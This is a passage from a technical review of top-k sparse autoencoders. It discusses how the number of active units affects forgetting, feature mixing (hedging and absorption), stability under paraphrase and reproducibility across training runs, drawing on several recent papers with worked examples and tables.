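Bricken and colleagues found that a smaller k, which makes the code sparser, reduced forgetting but did not give the best accuracy in ordinary training, where all the classes are available together. Their method also needed a fixed set of input features. When they trained it jointly with the image network that supplied those features, many units died and the network failed to learn continually.

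Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, explain why a fixed encoder makes the problem easier. With a fixed encoder and a linear final layer, as in the 2018 experiment, interference between two inputs depends only on the product of the two inputs' codes. If the encoder is also learning, interference has a second term that depends on the slopes of the activation function at both inputs. Two inputs can interfere through this term even if their codes don't overlap. For example, the tanh function is zero at zero but has its steepest slope there.

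That objection mostly does not apply to hard selection, because a discarded unit has zero slope as well as zero activation. If two inputs share no winners, both terms are zero. However, the formula describes only very small updates, and a larger change to the encoder can alter which units win on other inputs. Lan and colleagues propose a bell-shaped activation function, h/(1 + |x/a|^d), which is close to zero and nearly flat outside a limited range. It has no ranking step and improved learning in their agents even when the agents could store very little past experience.

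Two recent systems keep top-k but choose the winners by a random projection of the input. *Active perception and disentangled representations allow continual, episodic zero and few-shot learning* (2026) uses the projection to select k cells of a memory and sums their contents to estimate action-values. In *Episodic looking*, Rawlinson and Kowadlo (2026) use top-k in a reinforcement-learning agent that adjusts how a frozen image network processes a picture. A fixed random projection selects 32 units in each hidden layer, so learning can't change which units win on a given input. The selection doesn't depend on the units' own activations, so it can discard the largest one.

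Rawlinson and Kowadlo can accept this because they leave generalisation to the image network and use the sparse layers mainly to keep memories separate. On new kinds of image from familiar categories, their system forgot less than the image network trained by itself, but was slightly less accurate overall than existing continual learners. The system and the image network differ in many ways besides top-k, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule.

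Restricting which parameters change can also limit interference. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) does this in language models with a large bank of memory slots. The method ranks the slots with TF-IDF, a formula from text search that favours items common in one text but rare elsewhere, and updates only the highest-ranked ones. On factual questions, this gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than updating the whole model or using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Slots below the cutoff keep their contents, and the model can still use them for later inputs.

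## When k is too small, the features themselves change

The filters that Makhzani and Frey's autoencoders learned from handwritten digits changed with k, from small fragments of strokes to almost whole digits. Nobody has a definitive list of the features in a digit, so those experiments could not show which filters were correct. SAEs for language models have a more definite goal, which is to give each feature the model uses its own unit. In *Sparse but Wrong* (released in 2025, published at ICML in 2026), David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso argue that too small an L0 defeats this goal. As well as removing features from the code, it changes the dictionary, because units that mix several features then give a lower reconstruction error than units that each represent one.

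A language model turns each token into a long vector at every layer. According to the linear representation hypothesis, this vector is a sum of feature directions, one for each concept that applies to the token. At the token "Canada", the sum might include directions for countries, North America, nouns and words that start with C. A model can have far more of these directions than dimensions if they overlap only slightly, an arrangement called superposition. The SAE receives only the sums and has to recover the directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the average number of features active on an input the true L0. Researchers can set it in artificial data, but they don't know it for a language model.

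### Two features and one active unit

Suppose the data contain two features whose directions are orthogonal unit vectors. The first is active alone on 20 per cent of inputs, the second alone on another 20 per cent, both together on another 20 per cent, and neither on the remaining 40 per cent. An active feature always has strength 1. The SAE has two units, uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, and keeps one activation per input.

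The correct dictionary gives each feature its own unit. It reconstructs a single feature exactly, but when both features are present it leaves one out, which gives a squared error of 1. Its expected error is therefore 0.2.

Now tilt the first unit's direction by an angle t towards the second feature, and leave the second unit unchanged. On inputs with only the first feature, the tilted unit no longer points exactly at the input, and the error is sin²t. On inputs with both features, its activation is cos t + sin t. This is larger than the second unit's activation of 1, so the tilted unit wins, with an error of 2 − (cos t + sin t)², or 1 − sin 2t. The expected error becomes

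0.2 sin²t + 0.2(1 − sin 2t).

For small angles, the first term grows with the square of t while the second falls in proportion to t, so any small tilt reduces the error. A tilt of five degrees reduces it from 0.2 to 0.167, and the minimum is at 31.7 degrees.

| Active features | Probability | Error, correct dictionary | Error, tilted by 31.7° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0.2 | 0 | 0.276 |
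| Second only | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.2 | 1 | 0.106 |
| Expected error | | 0.2 | 0.076 |

No other pair of directions has a lower error with one active unit, but the tilted unit misrepresents the data. Its direction combines 0.85 of the first feature with 0.53 of the second, so when only the first is present, the reconstruction also contains 0.45 of the second.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two general results of this kind. Theorem F.1 covers two orthogonal features and two units, only one of which can be active at a time. It assumes that the encoder and decoder share their weights, that there are no offsets, and that inputs have more than one active feature on average. Under these assumptions, the dictionary with the lowest expected error mixes the features. The paper incorrectly states that the average exceeds one whenever the features sometimes occur together. In the example above,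 they sometimes occur together, but the average is 0.8. Mixing still reduces the error there because some inputs have two active features, even though the average is below one.

Theorem F.2 uses this weaker condition and allows any k and any number of orthogonal features, with one unit for each. Suppose that on some inputs the unit for feature i is among the k largest, while feature j is active but its unit is not. The correct dictionary is then not even a local minimum of the expected error, so gradient descent moves away from it. The proof tilts unit i by a small amount ε towards feature j. On those inputs, the error falls by about 2ε times the product of the two features' strengths. On all other inputs, it rises by at most an amount proportional to ε², which is much smaller for small ε. The theorem also assumes that strengths vary enough to rule out exact ties. The example has ties, but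 if its strengths varied slightly around 1, a small tilt would still reduce the error, though about half as much at first.

The condition of Theorem F.2 holds for per-input top-k if any input has more than k active features. So setting k to the true L0 is not enough, because L0 is an average and some inputs will have more active features than that.

### Artificial data with known features

The experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* avoid this problem by using BatchTopK, which fixes only the average L0 and allows it to be fractional. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test per-input top-k separately, but they expect their results to apply to it. By their theorem, per-input top-k should be at least as vulnerable as BatchTopK.

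Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest model has five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions. Each feature is active on 40 per cent of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. An SAE trained with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. They then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary, to rule out that the SAE had failed to find it. The SAE still moved away from it during training. The units for features 1 to 4 each gained a component of feature 0, but no component of each other's features. When the correlations were −0.4 instead, the same units gained a negative component of feature 0.

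The mixing grew as L0 fell further below 2. Below 1.7, the units hardly resembled the true features. The same pattern appeared when the features overlapped slightly, as they would in a language model.

In a larger model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs at L0 values of 5, 11 and 18. The SAE trained at 11 recovered all the features. At 5, every unit was a mixture of features, and the units for the most common features were the worst. At 18, many units were still correct, but not all.

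Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested whether a wrong L0 early in training does lasting harm. They started one SAE at an L0 of 20 and another at 2, brought both to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps, and then trained them for another 5,000. The SAE that started at 20 ended with the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong ones. They think the mixtures learned at a low L0 form a local minimum that is hard to leave, although a longer final phase might have helped. The result suggests that lowering k during training is safer than raising it. Makhzani and Frey also started with a large k and lowered it, but they did so to prevent dead units.

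### Why correlation determines the mixture

When the features in the five-feature model were uncorrelated, the SAE with an L0 of 1.8 did not mix them. Theorem F.2 doesn't predict this, because it only requires that features sometimes occur together. It doesn't explain the negative components either, since the tilt in its proof is always towards the missing feature.

A likely reason is that the theorem leaves out the offset that a real SAE adds to every reconstruction. The offset can supply a typical amount of a missing feature, so a unit needs to supply only the difference. Suppose a unit has activation 1 when its own feature is present and 0 otherwise, and no unit represents a second feature. To minimise the squared error, the offset should contain the second feature in an amount equal to the fraction of inputs that have it when the unit is inactive. The unit's direction should then contain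 it in an amount equal to the fraction when the unit is active minus the fraction when it is inactive.

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied almost exactly this case, an SAE with a single unit and data with two features. The mixtures they found have the same signs as those in this calculation.

| Relation between the features | Second present when first is | Second present when first is not | Difference | What the unit learned |
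|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | First feature only |
| Second occurs only with first | 20% | 0% | +0.2 | First plus some of the second |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | +0.1 | First plus some of the second |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | First minus some of the second |

In the independent case, the offset contained the second feature at a strength of 0.2, matching the calculated value. A strong L1 penalty prevented mixing in the positively correlated case, because a unit that contains both features is active more often and so incurs a larger penalty. It did not help when the second feature occurred only with the first, or when the correlation was negative, because mixing doesn't make the unit active more often in those cases.

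Chanin and colleagues call this behaviour feature hedging. In their experiments, the SAE was too narrow, with fewer units than features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, the SAE has enough units but too few can be active at once, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat as another form of hedging.

Negative correlations would be especially common in language, because most topics have little to do with each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a unit for French poetry that contains a negative component of Harry Potter. They suspect that such mixtures contribute to the disappointing results of steering, which changes a model's behaviour by increasing or decreasing one unit's activation. Steering with a mixed unit pushes the model towards a combination of features that may never occur in real text.

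### Reconstruction error can favour the wrong dictionary

Papers on SAEs usually compare methods by plotting reconstruction error against L0. The method with lower error at the same L0 looks better, and choosing L0 seems to be a matter of how much error to accept in return for sparsity. Gao and colleagues partly used this approach when they compared top-k with L1 and gated SAEs.

For the 50-feature model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE whose directions were exactly the true features, limited it to an L0 of 5 and tested it on 100,000 inputs. Its mean squared error was 4.88. The SAE they had trained at that L0, in which every unit was a mixture, had an error of 2.73. On a plot of error against L0, the correct dictionary would therefore look worse than the wrong one. The trained SAE still has the lower error at an L0 of 1, where *The Sparsity vs Reconstruction Tradeoff Illusion*, a post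 that accompanies the paper, reports that the trained directions have almost nothing to do with the true features.

The problem arises only when L0 is below the true value. When L0 was 11, the trained SAE was identical to the correct one. Researchers could still learn something from reconstruction error if they knew that L0 was high enough, but they don't know this for a language model.

Top-k's lower error at a fixed L0 is therefore weak evidence that its units are closer to the model's features than an L1 SAE's units are. Gao and colleagues' other tests, such as predicting labelled features from single units, are more relevant to that question.

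Reconstruction and the quality of the units can also diverge on larger and more realistic artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. Some features are common and others rare, some are correlated, and some can occur only when a more general feature is present. The SAEs in its standard test have only 4,096 units, because SAEs for language models probably also have far fewer units than there are features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who also built this benchmark, compared five kinds of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45.

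Matryoshka SAEs, whose first units must reconstruct the input without the rest, learned the directions closest to the true features, even though their reconstructions were poor. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the input better but learned less accurate directions. They choose units one at a time, like the search that Coates and Ng used, which makes them more flexible than a single pass through an encoder. This flexibility let them fit the small accidental overlaps between features, which improved their reconstructions but not their directions. A better search for active units can therefore make a low reconstruction error an even weaker sign of a good dictionary.

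### Looking for the right L0 in language models

Without a list of true features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso must detect mixing indirectly. If many units contain a component of the same common feature, their directions will resemble each other. They therefore average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of dictionary directions, where cosine similarity is the inner product after scaling both directions to length one. Mutual coherence is the largest of these absolute values rather than their average. In the two-feature example, the average is 0 for the correct dictionary and 0.53 for the tilted one. More generally, if two otherwise orthogonal units contain amounts γ₁ and γ₂ of a shared feature, their absolute similarity is |γ₁γ₂|.

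On the 50-feature data, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. When an SAE had only 25 units, this average was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are active at once on average. The units were also cleanest near that value, though still imperfect because the SAE was too narrow. The best L0 therefore depends on the number of units and should be lower for a narrower SAE.

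Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 units on the language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, using 500 million tokens of text for each SAE. In both models, decoder similarity was high at very low L0, fell steeply as L0 increased, and levelled off at an L0 of around 200. They also tested the SAEs by sparse probing, in which a classifier tries to detect a labelled property of a text using only a few selected units. Across more than 100 tasks, the scores were highest at about the same L0. In a further set of SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2b, the best L0 appeared to be between 200 and 250.

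Most publicly available SAEs have a much lower L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked at those listed on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs, and found that most were below 100. If their estimate is right, many of the units that researchers have been interpreting are mixtures of features.

The agreement between the two measures is the main evidence that the results on artificial data carry over to language models, but it is indirect. Probing could get worse at a low L0 just because the code leaves out information that the classifier needs, even if every direction were correct. Decoder similarity measures the directions themselves, so it is better evidence of mixing. However, this assumes that the true features are nearly orthogonal. If a model gives related concepts similar directions, a correct dictionary will also have high decoder similarity.

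The measure also doesn't determine one best L0. On Gemma-2-2b's layer 5, the curve is almost flat over a wide range, and its lowest point lies in the flat part, not at the bend near 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the measure mainly to rule out values that are clearly too low, together with probing where labelled data exist. The measure also requires training a series of SAEs. They tried adjusting L0 automatically during training instead, which worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

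A language model may not have a true L0 at all. The experiments assume that a feature is either active or not, with a typical strength when it is. A reader of *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, an earlier post on the same work, asked what the aim should be if a model has almost infinitely many features, most of them rare. The reply was that this is a problem for choosing the number of units, since hopefully only a limited number of features would still be active on any one input. That is reasonable for rare features, but weak ones are harder to count. If strengths vary continuously down to zero, the number of active features depends on the threshold for calling a feature active.

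### Too large, or both at once

Choosing a very large L0 is also risky. When an SAE can use more units than it needs, many different dictionaries can reconstruct the data perfectly, so reconstruction error no longer distinguishes the correct one. In the two-feature example with k = 2, any two non-parallel directions in the plane can reconstruct every input exactly if activations can be negative and the encoder has its own weights.

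The evidence varies on how much harm is done when L0 is too high. In the 50-feature model, many units were still correct when L0 was 18 instead of 11. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* found more damage in a model with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5. Some units were slightly wrong at an L0 of 6, and most were completely wrong at 8, which is proportionally about as far above the true value as 18 is above 11. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, by different researchers, also found worse dictionaries at larger k. The damage looks different from that of a low L0, since units don't systematically mix in correlated features, and the units for rare features degrade first rather than those for common ones.

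The same post suggests combining two reconstruction losses, one at a low L0 and one at a high L0. With L0 values of 4 and 8, weighting the losses equally still left some mixing. When the loss at 8 counted 20 times as much as the loss at 4, the SAE recovered all 20 features, even though neither value was correct. Gao and colleagues' Multi-TopK also combines two losses, but it gives the loss at the larger k only an eighth of the weight of the loss at the smaller k, so the toy result gives little reason to expect it to prevent mixing.

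A single L0 can also be too low for some units and too high for others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for this in SAEs on Gemma-2-2b by projecting the training inputs onto every dictionary direction. Most features are absent from most inputs, so a clean direction should usually give a projection near zero, while a mixture of features gives larger positive and negative projections. At L0s of 10 and 2,000, the projections were widely spread. At 200, they were much closer to zero. At 750, most were closer still, but a second group of large positive projections appeared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some units became cleaner at 750 while others became mixtures.

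This is plausible for BatchTopK, which applies one cutoff to all units. JumpReLU SAEs, which have separate cutoffs, did much better on probing at high L0. The two methods also differ in how they are trained, so the comparison doesn't prove that separate cutoffs are the cause.

### Hedging in wide SAEs, and absorption

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 new units to a trained SAE and continuing to train it. If an old unit had been representing part of a feature that now had its own unit, the old unit's direction should lose that part. They measured how much of the change in the old directions lay along the new ones, compared with random directions. As a control, they trained an unchanged copy of the SAE for the same time. In one case, they added a single unit, which came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old unit that changed most along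 the new unit's direction represented "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly for such links.

On Gemma-2-2b, hedging was far more severe in SAEs with 4,096 units or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536. A very low L0 also increased hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, though much less than having few units did. The test for hedging, which adds units to an SAE, reveals only mixtures with features that had no unit before. It could miss much of the mixing in the artificial data of *Sparse but Wrong*, where a low L0 mixed features that already had units of their own. This may explain why the results seem to conflict with the importance that paper gives to L0.

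Absorption is a separate problem that becomes worse with more units. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined a unit in a Gemma-2-2b SAE that seemed to represent words starting with S. It was active on most such words, but on "short" a unit for that specific word was active instead. The "short" unit's direction contained a small component of "starts with S", and its activation was large enough to supply about as much of that feature as the usual unit would have. Switching off the "short" unit strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but had no significant effect after the S component was removed from the unit's direction.

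A small change to the two-feature example shows why limiting the number of active units encourages absorption. Suppose the second feature never occurs without the first, just as "short" always starts with S. With k = 1, the correct dictionary must leave out one feature whenever both are present, but a dictionary with one unit for the first feature and another for the sum of both reconstructs every input exactly. In the numerical example that accompanies Theorem F.1, which has this structure, tilting the first unit lowers the expected error from 0.4 to 0.154, while the absorbing dictionary would lower it to zero.

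Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in SAEs with lower L0 and in those with more units. Most of their tests used JumpReLU SAEs, but top-k SAEs trained on Llama-3.2-1b also showed absorption. A unit that has lost some cases to absorption can still look easy to interpret, because the texts that activate it fit its description. The gaps show up only when someone tests the unit on inputs that should activate it.

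The first-letter tests point to a lower best L0 than the estimate of 200. Single units identified first letters best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2b's layers and about 50 to 100 in the second half. At lower values, the units missed many words that began with their letter, and at higher values they were active on many words that didn't. These SAEs differed in their number of units and training from those in *Sparse but Wrong*, and the later paper's probing tasks covered many more properties. Chanin and colleagues also warned against reading an optimal L0 from their first-letter plots, because the results varied between letters. Still, the difference suggests that the best L0 depends on the feature and on how researchers test for it.

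Remedies for hedging and absorption can work against each other. A Matryoshka SAE reduces absorption because its first few units must reconstruct the input without help from more specific ones. But those first units form a very narrow SAE, so they hedge more. In the hedging paper, Chanin and colleagues gave the smaller groups of units less weight in the loss. In an artificial example with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 made the two errors nearly cancel. On Gemma-2-2b, giving each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several measures, though not all.

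These arguments describe which dictionaries have the lowest loss, but training doesn't necessarily find them. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs with a sparsity penalty on artificial data in which some features occur only together with others. None recovered the full dictionary, and none merged features in the way theory predicts for the simplest case. Their reconstructions were nearly perfect, but typical directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the closest true feature, and about ten times too many units were active. The runs covered ten of the 165 planned combinations of settings, and they don't test the effect of a small k directly because they didn't use top-k.

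## Features near the cutoff that vanish when a text is reworded

According to *Sparse but Wrong*, most published SAEs keep too few units active. Raising k, however, moves the cutoff further down each input's ranking, where activations tend to be closer together, so a small change in the input can more easily change which units are kept. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested top-k SAEs on texts and their paraphrases. They found that with a larger k, the units they call rare were less likely, on average, to stay active when the wording changed.

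### Losing a place to a competitor

Per-input top-k compares each unit's activation with the others, so a unit can be set to zero because another unit's activation rises, even if its own stays the same. In the invented input x1, units A to D have activations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and with k = 2 the rule keeps A and B. Suppose x1 is a text, and a paraphrase raises C to 0.82 but leaves the other activations unchanged. The rule now keeps A and C and sets B to zero, and it would do the same if B had risen to 0.81.

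Huang and colleagues use the margin to measure how close such a swap is. The margin is the k-th largest activation minus the next largest, or 0.1 for x1. Each selected unit also has an active margin, its own activation minus the largest one that lost, which is 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B. A paraphrase changes the active margin by some amount, and the unit loses its place if the margin becomes negative. If the changes follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a unit with active margin m loses its place with probability

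Φ((−m − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With μ = 0 and σ = 0.1, B would lose its place on 16 per cent of paraphrases and A on 2 per cent.

A unit can also become inactive while remaining in the top k. The SAEs in this study set negative activations to zero after selection, so a selected unit is active only if its value is positive. Selected units rarely had negative values in Gao and colleagues' SAEs, but Huang and colleagues report that at larger k the k-th largest activation is frequently negative.

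Feature sensitivity is the probability that a unit active on one text is also active on a paraphrase of it. The measure comes from *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025), which used newly written texts of the same kind instead of paraphrases. Tian and colleagues give the example of a unit that seems to represent harmful requests. Even if every text that activates it is a harmful request, we can't tell from those texts how many other harmful requests leave it inactive.

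### How k affects rare units

Huang and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with 3,072, 6,144 or 12,288 units and k set to 32, 64 or 128. They trained three SAEs for each of the nine combinations, each on 10 million tokens. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked that they kept the original meaning.

| | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of rare units | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
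| Inputs with a margin below 0.01 | 10% | 27% | 54% |

The number of units had little effect on sensitivity, which averaged 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 from the narrowest SAEs to the widest. Reconstruction improved as sensitivity fell. With 12,288 units, the reconstruction error dropped from 1.35 at k = 32 to 0.89 at k = 128. Choosing k by reconstruction error would therefore tend to favor the SAEs with the least stable rare units.

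Here, "rare" units are active on 0.5 to 5 per cent of tokens, medium units on 5 to 50 per cent, and common units on at least half. In the SAEs with 12,288 units and k = 128, about 2,600 units were rare, 511 medium and 24 common. Almost three-quarters of the live units were active on less than 0.5 per cent of tokens, and Huang and colleagues left them out because they had too few examples of each.

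Medium units lost about as much sensitivity as rare ones, though the paper describes the loss as specific to rare units. When the number of units rose from 3,072 to 12,288 and k rose with it from 32 to 128, sensitivity fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare units and from 0.683 to 0.617 for medium ones. Only the few common units stayed near the maximum, falling from 0.998 to 0.956.

Different units also fall within the fixed bounds at different values of k, because quadrupling k makes the average unit win four times as often. Quadrupling the number of units as well cancels this effect. With k = 32 and 3,072 units, or k = 128 and 12,288 units, the average unit wins on about 1 per cent of tokens. Between these two settings, the sensitivity of rare units fell by 6.5 percentage points, compared with 14.8 points in the table. The effect of k may therefore depend on the number of units, but Huang and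 colleagues report only averages, not results for each of the nine combinations.

A larger k also changes which activations are counted. With k = 3, the rule keeps A, B and C on both the original x1 and its paraphrase, so B survives the rewording. Units that would have won at a smaller k are now further above the cutoff, but the rule also admits lower-ranked units, which are easier to lose. Average sensitivity can therefore fall even if every unit that would have won at the smaller k has become more reliable. Huang and colleagues don't follow the same activations across values of k, so their result doesn't establish that a smaller k would preserve any feature. A smaller k might just remove the fragile activations from both texts.

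### What the drop rates measure

To test whether small margins predict dropout, Huang and colleagues sorted the selected units by active margin into eight equal groups. The table shows five of these groups.

| Group | Average rank, original | Average rank, paraphrase | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest the cutoff) | 120 | 156 | 94.1% |
| 3 | 88 | 120 | 83.0% |
| 4 | 72 | 99 | 67.7% |
| 6 | 41 | 57 | 20.3% |
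| 8 (farthest) | 10 | 13 | 0.6% |

The trend is steep, but these rates combine the two causes of dropout. Huang and colleagues say they report the causes separately, yet they give no figure for either. They say only that a "substantial share" of the candidates had non-positive values on the original text, so those units had never been active. The eight groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 pairs of texts, so they appear to include every selected unit, active or not.

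The fourth group's ranks suggest that non-positive values account for many of the drops. Its units had an average rank of 99 on the paraphrase, well inside the top 128, but 68 per cent of them counted as dropped. If all the dropped units had fallen out of the top 128, each would rank 129th or lower, and the rest would need an average rank of 37 or better, although the whole group had averaged 72 on the original text.

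Huang and colleagues also report the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen dropout had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen survivor. It is 0.5 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one. The AUROC was 0.728 on layer 8 and between 0.747 and 0.850 on six other layers. The rates in the eight groups would imply about 0.90, so the layer 8 figure must come from a different set of cases, perhaps only the units that were active. The 0.728 figure is the safer guide to how well margins predict dropout.

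A check on a published SAE for Gemma 2 9B is cleaner because it counts only units that were active on the original text. That SAE uses JumpReLU, so its cutoffs are thresholds instead of ranks. When the text was reworded, 62 per cent of the activations nearest their threshold disappeared, compared with 1.5 per cent of those farthest from it.

The sensitivity test also differs from how researchers normally use SAEs. Huang and colleagues trained their SAEs on the vectors of single tokens but tested them on the average of all the token vectors in a text of up to 64 tokens. A unit that responds strongly to one word may respond weakly to that average, so the results may not hold when researchers apply an SAE to one token at a time.

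### Stabilising the ranking

Huang and colleagues' remedy, pairwise rank stabilisation, adds a second loss to the reconstruction error. For a text x and its paraphrase x′, the loss takes the units that were active on x and compares their activations on x′ with those of the R units just below the cutoff. It combines the R activations into a soft average,

h = log((1/R) Σⱼ exp(aⱼ(x′))),

which lies between their mean and their maximum. Each unit i that was active on x then has the penalty

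max(0, γ − (aᵢ(x′) − h)).

The loss is the average penalty times a weight λ. Huang and colleagues used γ = 0.01, R = 8 and λ = 0.004.

The penalty acts mainly on units well below the cutoff. In the paraphrase of x1, with k = 2 and R = 2, the units just below the cutoff are B at 0.8 and D at 0.6. Their soft average is 0.705, so B has no penalty even though it has dropped out. If the paraphrase had also lowered B to 0.5, the soft average would be 0.551 and B's penalty would be 0.061. Using only eight competitors out of 12,288 units keeps the soft average closer to the cutoff than in this example.

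The next table compares training methods for SAEs with 12,288 units and k = 128. Each result is the average of five training runs with different random starting weights.

| Added to the reconstruction loss | Sensitivity of rare units | Inputs near the cutoff | Reconstruction error | Live units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.585 | 54.0% | 0.880 | 96.7% |
| Agreement between paraphrases | 0.655 | 53.7% | 0.886 | 96.6% |
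| Wider margin at the cutoff | 0.428 | 26.8% | 3.584 | 73.2% |
| Rank stabilisation | 0.707 | 54.4% | 0.888 | 96.7% |

Forcing a wider margin halved the share of inputs near the cutoff but quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare units less stable. Rank stabilisation did not change the margins, but it changed which units stayed above the cutoff. Rewarding general agreement between paraphrases produced more than half the gain of rank stabilisation.

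Because Huang and colleagues had chosen R and λ using these texts, they repeated the test on 1,712 new pairs. The repair raised sensitivity from 0.467 to 0.555 (8.83 percentage points). Without the repair, sensitivity was 12 points lower on the new texts than on the old ones, so the measure depends heavily on the choice of texts.

The method has two small drawbacks, in that it needs paraphrases for training and raises reconstruction error by about 1 per cent. Less obviously, it also made the units more active on unrelated texts. In a separate check, the share of active rare units that stayed active on the true paraphrase rose from 69.0 to 75.5 per cent, while the share that were active on a paraphrase of some other text rose from 45.2 to 50.7 per cent. Most of the improvement may therefore come from units being active more often in general. The starting figure of 45.2 per cent is surprisingly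 high for units that are active on at most 5 per cent of tokens. Averaging the token vectors may be the reason.

The repair did less for other models. In SAEs trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the sensitivity of rare units fell from 0.987 to 0.929 when both k and the number of units quadrupled, and the repair raised it to 0.946. For Gemma 2 9B, k stayed at 64. Increasing the number of units from 16,384 to 65,536 lowered sensitivity from 0.672 to 0.647, and the repair changed it by −0.8 points, which is within the noise.

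Huang and colleagues suggest that the repair can help more when more inputs lie near the cutoff. The share was 74 per cent on Qwen and 19 per cent on Gemma. But a large share doesn't always mean low sensitivity, since the Qwen SAEs had both the largest share and the most stable units. As training on GPT-2 went from 200,000 to 10 million tokens, the share in the widest SAEs fell from 66.5 to 54.0 per cent, yet sensitivity also fell, from 0.793 to 0.585. Sensitivity must also depend on how far a paraphrase moves the activations, which is σ in the formula.

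### Is k too large or too small?

Huang and colleagues' results seem to favour a small k, while *Sparse but Wrong* favours a larger one. The two studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Huang and colleagues | *Sparse but Wrong* |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does a unit stay active on a paraphrase? | Does a unit's direction represent one feature? |
| Main language models | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b |
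| Selection | Per-input top-k | BatchTopK and JumpReLU |
| Units in the main tests | 3,072 to 12,288 | 32,768 |
| Active units | 32 to 128 | Wide range, best near 200 |
| Training tokens | 10 million | 500 million or more |
| Rare units | Active on 0.5 to 5% of tokens | No separate category |

The findings are compatible because a unit can represent exactly one feature and still be close to the cutoff, and a unit that mixes correlated features can be very stable. Nobody has tested whether mixing raises sensitivity, but it might, because a unit that contains part of a common feature gets some activation whenever that feature is present.

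Anyone choosing k between 32 and 128 still faces a practical conflict, but the evidence comes from very different SAEs. The best k depends on the model and the number of units, so 128 may be too high for a narrow SAE on a model as small as GPT-2. Sensitivity was also still falling between 1 million and 10 million tokens, so it is hard to predict at 500 million.

Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend for k. They tested 29 JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with average L0 values between 20 and 200. For a given number of units, sensitivity rose with L0. It fell as SAEs became wider, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 units to 0.85–0.87 with about a million. Both trends remained after the team adjusted for how often units were active. Results for seven types of SAE, including top-k, were noisier but generally showed the same trends.

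The generated texts appear to be a fair test. Human judges, who didn't know which texts were which, rated 79 per cent of the generated texts that failed to activate a unit as indistinguishable from texts that did activate it, and gave the same rating to 83 per cent of the genuine examples.

The disagreement probably comes from the choice of examples. Tian and colleagues modelled their new texts on 15 examples per unit, ten of which were the unit's strongest activations, while Huang and colleagues count every activation, including the marginal ones that a larger k admits. A larger k could therefore make strong responses more reliable while adding weak, unreliable ones. Leaving out rare units doesn't explain the disagreement, because Tian and colleagues excluded only units with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens. They could therefore include units active on about one token in 130,000,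 whereas Huang and colleagues' rare units are active on at least one in 200.

### Units that reappear in other training runs

Stability across training runs also falls as k rises. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained top-k SAEs with 8,192 units on layer 3 of Pythia-70m, a small language model. For each k, they trained three SAEs on the same 1 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the seed. They call a unit stable if each of the other two SAEs has a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that unit's direction.

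The share of stable units fell from 64.2 per cent at k = 64 to 55.7 per cent at k = 128 and 3.4 per cent at k = 256. Most units at k = 256 were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16 per cent were stable. The inputs had 512 dimensions, so an SAE with 256 active units has little need to be selective. The drop in stability may depend more on k relative to the size of the model than on k itself.

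Lim and colleagues also tried to predict which units are stable from a single training run. The best single predictor was neighbour crowding, the average cosine similarity between a unit's direction and the ten closest directions in the same dictionary. This measure is unrelated to crowding at the cutoff. Units with close neighbours reappeared more often, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated directions to be more stable. At k = 64, neighbour crowding alone predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for how often a unit was active. A classifier that combined these two with four other statistics reached 0.869.

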